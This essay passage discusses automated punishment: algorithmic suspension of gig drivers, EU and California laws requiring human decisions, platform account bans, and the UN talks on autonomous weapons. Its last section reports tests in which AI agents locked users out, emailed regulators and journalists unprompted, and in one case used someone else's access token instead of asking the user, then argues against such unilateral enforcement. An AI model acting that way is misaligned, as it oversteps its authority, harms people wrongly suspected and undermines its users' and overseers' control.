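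The fraud rules needed a lot of interpretation. According to NDTV Profit's *Uber Faces $966-Million Fine For Suspending Drivers Through Automated Systems*, the software could flag drivers for taking unnecessary detours or for accepting rides they didn't intend to complete. Software can easily detect that a driver took a longer route, but judging the detour unnecessary also requires knowing that the shorter route was open and that the passenger hadn't asked for a stop. Intention is even harder to establish, because a driver who hopes the passenger will cancel and a driver with a flat tyre may both sit in the same place for ten minutes.

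If a company removes every driver whose average rating falls below 4.5 stars, its program only has to compare two numbers, but the ratings are not votes on whether to dismiss anyone. A passenger who gives three stars is saying that the ride was mediocre, and nobody asked him whether the driver should lose her job. The company is making a similar mistake to the landlord who asked people whether a dog was large when he wanted to know whether it broke his rule. Some passengers also mark drivers down for things an employer should welcome, such as refusing to carry five people in a car with four seats.

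The threat of removal affects drivers who never lose their accounts. Human Rights Watch has interviewed platform drivers in about a dozen countries. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026), by Lena Simet and Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch, drivers describe accepting unsafe rides because refusing might lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. This fits Nozick's account of coercion by threat.

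In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The software's actual error rate may differ, because workers can't always tell what deactivated them, and some of those who were never cleared may have been innocent people who gave up. Still, if a human manager had to take back nearly half of her dismissals, her employer would probably stop letting her dismiss people.

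A human clerk could have made some of these mistakes too. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against the delivery company Deliveroo because its system reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. A supervisor using paper records and told to ignore excuses would have treated the riders just as badly. The riders objected to a rule with no exceptions, and Deliveroo could have resolved their complaint by adding exceptions.

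### A person must decide, or a person must check

Under the European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, any decision to restrict, suspend or end the account of someone who works through a platform "shall be taken by a human being". The directive goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR because this rule also covers partly automated decisions and makes no exception for contracts or consent.

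The worker must also get written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, and can discuss them with a named contact. If she asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. If the platform has infringed her rights, it must correct the decision or compensate her, and change or abandon the system if necessary. These protections are close to what Leah needed.

The directive also tries to keep reviewers out of a moral crumple zone, where they take the blame for decisions they had little control over. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their systems, train them, let them override the software, and not punish them for doing so. This is better than giving a referee a recommendation and five minutes to review it, but "enough people" is vague, and a manager could still approve every suspension without reading it.

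The rule can put passengers at risk. Suppose a passenger reports at night that his driver is drunk. A member of staff who is awake can suspend the driver within a minute, but if nobody is awake, the driver may pick up several more people before anyone acts. An automatic suspension that lapsed after an hour unless a person confirmed it would do the driver very little harm and might save his passengers' lives. The directive treats this suspension the same as one that lasts a month, although the driver's claim to a human decision seems weak for the first hour and much stronger after a month.

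Most workers don't have these protections yet. National governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into law. Stawiska (2026) reported the next day, in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, that all but four had missed the deadline. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and notes that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. A few days earlier, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) had counted only three, without Lithuania, and found that eight governments, including Germany's, hadn't published a draft. A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so a courier in Berlin still has to rely mainly on Article 22.

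From 1 July 2027, by contrast, California will bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone, under a law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. An employer that relies on one "primarily" must have a person corroborate the result, and can't use the result if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the law doesn't define "primarily". The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the law because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

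The person may corroborate the result with the same data the system used, which could make the check nearly useless. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing Rosa because her scanner was idle for 40 minutes. Her manager opens the scanner's log, sees the same 40 minutes and confirms the dismissal. If he had asked Rosa, he would have learned that the scanner's battery was flat. The law allows him to look at personnel files and interview witnesses, but apparently doesn't require it.

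The California law does not cover app drivers who are legally classed as independent contractors. A bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have covered contractors, as well as decisions about hiring and promotion, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

The two laws seem to answer different objections. California's rule requires corroboration to catch mistakes, so it would lose much of its purpose if the software stopped making them. The European rule would still require a person to make the decision to dismiss a driver, even when the software had judged the driver correctly. That fits Susienka's view that someone should bear the weight of such a decision, although a lawmaker who cared only about errors might also choose the European rule because it is harder to evade.

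### Account bans and terms of service

A café that bars a rude customer usually isn't coercing him, because it has only stopped serving him and he can drink his coffee somewhere else. Companies that close accounts can make the same argument, and it is correct for something like a houseplant forum.

A private sanction can become more like a fine when the user has no alternative, as when a musician's whole audience is on one platform. It can also do so because the company may keep something that belongs to the user. In 2022 the New York Times reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his small son's infection because a nurse asked for pictures. Google's software flagged the photographs as child abuse, and the company closed his account, which held years of email and family photographs. The police investigated him and found no crime, but Google still refused to reopen the account.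 He lost much more than most drivers caught speeding do.

The company will reply that the user it banned agreed to its terms of service, and sometimes that is a good answer. A chess site, for example, forbids players to use a computer to choose their moves, and nearly everyone who joins knows this and wants the rule enforced. If the site also announces that a program will ban cheats automatically, and a player chooses it over a rival site for that reason, he has accepted both the standard and the machine that applies it, which makes this one of the best cases for the argument from accepted standards.

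The father's situation was different. He surely accepted a ban on images of child abuse, but he complained that his picture wasn't one. Many terms of service also let the company close an account whenever it sees fit. A user who agrees to that has let the company choose a standard later, rather than accepting one herself. How freely she agreed also matters, since someone who urgently needs an account to find work is in a poor position to bargain over the terms.

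The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, lets software make the first decision to ban an account. The platform must tell the user why it banned her and whether it used automated means, and she then has at least six months to complain. The platform may not decide her complaint solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decision. Small companies are exempt from the complaint rules.

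Letting a machine act before a person reviews the case makes sense where mistakes are easy to undo. A platform that receives a million spam posts in a night can't have a person read each one first, and someone whose harmless post disappears for two days has lost little. It makes less sense for a trader who sells everything through one account, since she may have missed the Christmas season by the time a person reads her complaint. A courier in the same position would be entitled to a human decision before losing his account, at least in countries that have adopted the Platform Work Directive. The law treats them differently because it classifies their work differently, although both may need the account to pay the rent.

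### Weapons and the UN talks

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. Governments have discussed them under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than ten years. In October 2026, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument to regulate these weapons.

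The convention's review conference met in Geneva the following month and ended early on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. A group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one government can block what the experts propose.

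The best argument for letting a machine decide to kill is that it can take the risk of waiting. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint has perhaps two seconds to decide whether an approaching car contains a bomb or a family whose brakes have failed. If he holds his fire and there is a bomb, he dies. A robot in his place could let the car come right up to it, because losing a robot matters much less. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that machines could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, partly because they needn't protect themselves. If he is right, the family has a strong claim to have a robot at the checkpoint instead of a soldier.

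The argument assumes that the robot can tell a bomber from a family after waiting, and that its owners would program it to wait. An army that wanted to save money on robots might not. But these doubts concern particular weapons, and better engineering and stricter orders could remove them.

The strongest argument on the other side is that a lethal mistake can't be put right afterwards. Elsewhere, refunds, reasons and appeals do much to make automatic decisions tolerable, but they can't help someone who has been killed. The same is true when a soldier shoots someone, so this alone doesn't count against the machine. But the soldier can still hold his fire if he sees something nobody planned for, such as a wounded man crawling out of a trench with a white vest in his hand. An officer who launched an autonomous drone an hour earlier can't do this, and has to trust that its designers planned for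 such a case. If they didn't, every drone with the same software will make the same mistake until someone notices, whereas a thousand soldiers are unlikely to misread the vest in the same way.

This objection might also weaken, since a machine could learn to recognise surrender very reliably. At present it seems strong enough to rule out some uses but not others. The laws of war forbid attacking people who are surrendering, and forbid attacks expected to harm civilians excessively compared with the military advantage. Deciding what is excessive takes about as much moral judgement as any decision a court makes. The civilians also never accepted the standard in any sense that would make their deaths easier to justify to them. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles raises hardly any of these questions, as long as nothing else in the area looks like a missile.

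The Red Cross similarly wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. On the argument from waiting, the ban on targeting people might lead to more deaths if machines one day became much better than soldiers at sparing civilians. A treaty could therefore require governments to review the ban after a fixed period, though a government that had already built such weapons would be an unreliable judge of how well they worked.

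### AI agents that act against their users

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that can take actions such as sending email or running commands on a computer. In May 2025 Anthropic published a report, called a system card, on how its model Claude Opus 4 behaved in tests. Some tests put the model in invented situations where its users were doing something seriously wrong, gave it access to a command line, and told it something like "take initiative". It frequently took drastic action, including locking users out of systems and sending mass emails to journalists and the police.

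In one test, the model worked for a fictional drug company that had instructed it to act boldly in service of values such as integrity and public welfare. When it found records suggesting that the company had falsified safety data from a clinical trial, it emailed American regulators, though nobody had told it to look for fraud or report it. Anthropic warned that such behaviour could go wrong if users gave an agent incomplete or misleading information, and advised caution with such instructions.

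The law forbids falsifying trial data, so the model was applying an existing standard. But no rule specified what an assistant should do when it suspected a breach. It could have asked the user about the records, refused to continue, told the company's lawyers or emailed a regulator. An instruction to act well doesn't settle which of these is right, so nobody can claim that the model followed the same rule an official would have. It would also be odd to call the model a mere instrument of the company it reported.

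A defender could still claim that the model did what a decent employee would have done. Researchers could test this by giving the same records to experienced staff and asking what they would do. They would need many versions of the case, because the models' behaviour changes with details that have little to do with the wrongdoing. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found that agents reported misconduct much more often when their instructions nudged them to act morally, and less often when their task was more complex. Busy people may overlook a fraud too, so the effect of task complexity doesn't distinguish the models from employees. But the effect of the moral nudge makes it hard to say that the model follows a consistent standard for when to report someone.

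The most promising version is that people would endorse the report on reflection. The patients who would have taken the drug surely would. But they would be endorsing a report of real fraud, and an agent has to act on suspicion. Suppose agents handle a million office tasks, and 100 of them involve serious fraud. The agents catch all 100, but they also misread one honest task in every thousand:

999,900 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1,000 false reports

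About ten in every eleven people they report are then innocent. An agent that sees only one folder may easily misread it. For example, it might find large payments to the director's brother and have no way to know that the board approved them in an unrecorded meeting. An accountant with the same suspicion could ask someone.

Reporting a person and locking her out also need different justifications. The neighbour with the radar gun can't fine a speeding driver, but she may call the police and leave the decision to them. Reporting can still do harm, especially if the email also goes to journalists, but it leaves the verdict to someone with authority. An agent that locks an accountant out of her computer imposes the penalty itself, and general agreement that fraud is wrong doesn't give it the authority to do that. A lockout may be defensible in an emergency, such as when someone is about to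 delete the only evidence that a drug is dangerous, but the justification is then that it protects people.

Developers have since written rules that tell their models not to do this. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts that reporting severe misconduct without permission could be right in principle. It asks the model to rule this out for now because its judgement isn't good enough, mistakes would do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Anthropic explicitly ties the rule to these conditions, so it may change as the models improve. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec rules out acting as an enforcer of laws or morality. Both companies let their models refuse to help.

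An AI agent can disobey a written rule. In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 described a test in which the model needed access to a code-sharing website. It found and used someone else's access token instead of asking the user to log in. This shows that an agent may exceed its authority during an ordinary task. It is poor evidence that the model would report its users or lock them out, because the model wasn't punishing anyone.

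The rules against unauthorised reporting can also harm people, because a fraud that an assistant notices but doesn't report may continue. A company can reduce that risk by deciding in advance what its assistant should report and to whom. For instance, it could have the assistant report every payment above £10,000 that lacks a second signature to a compliance officer, and tell its staff that it does this. The accountant would then know the rule before she opened the folder, and the officer could ask her about the director's brother.
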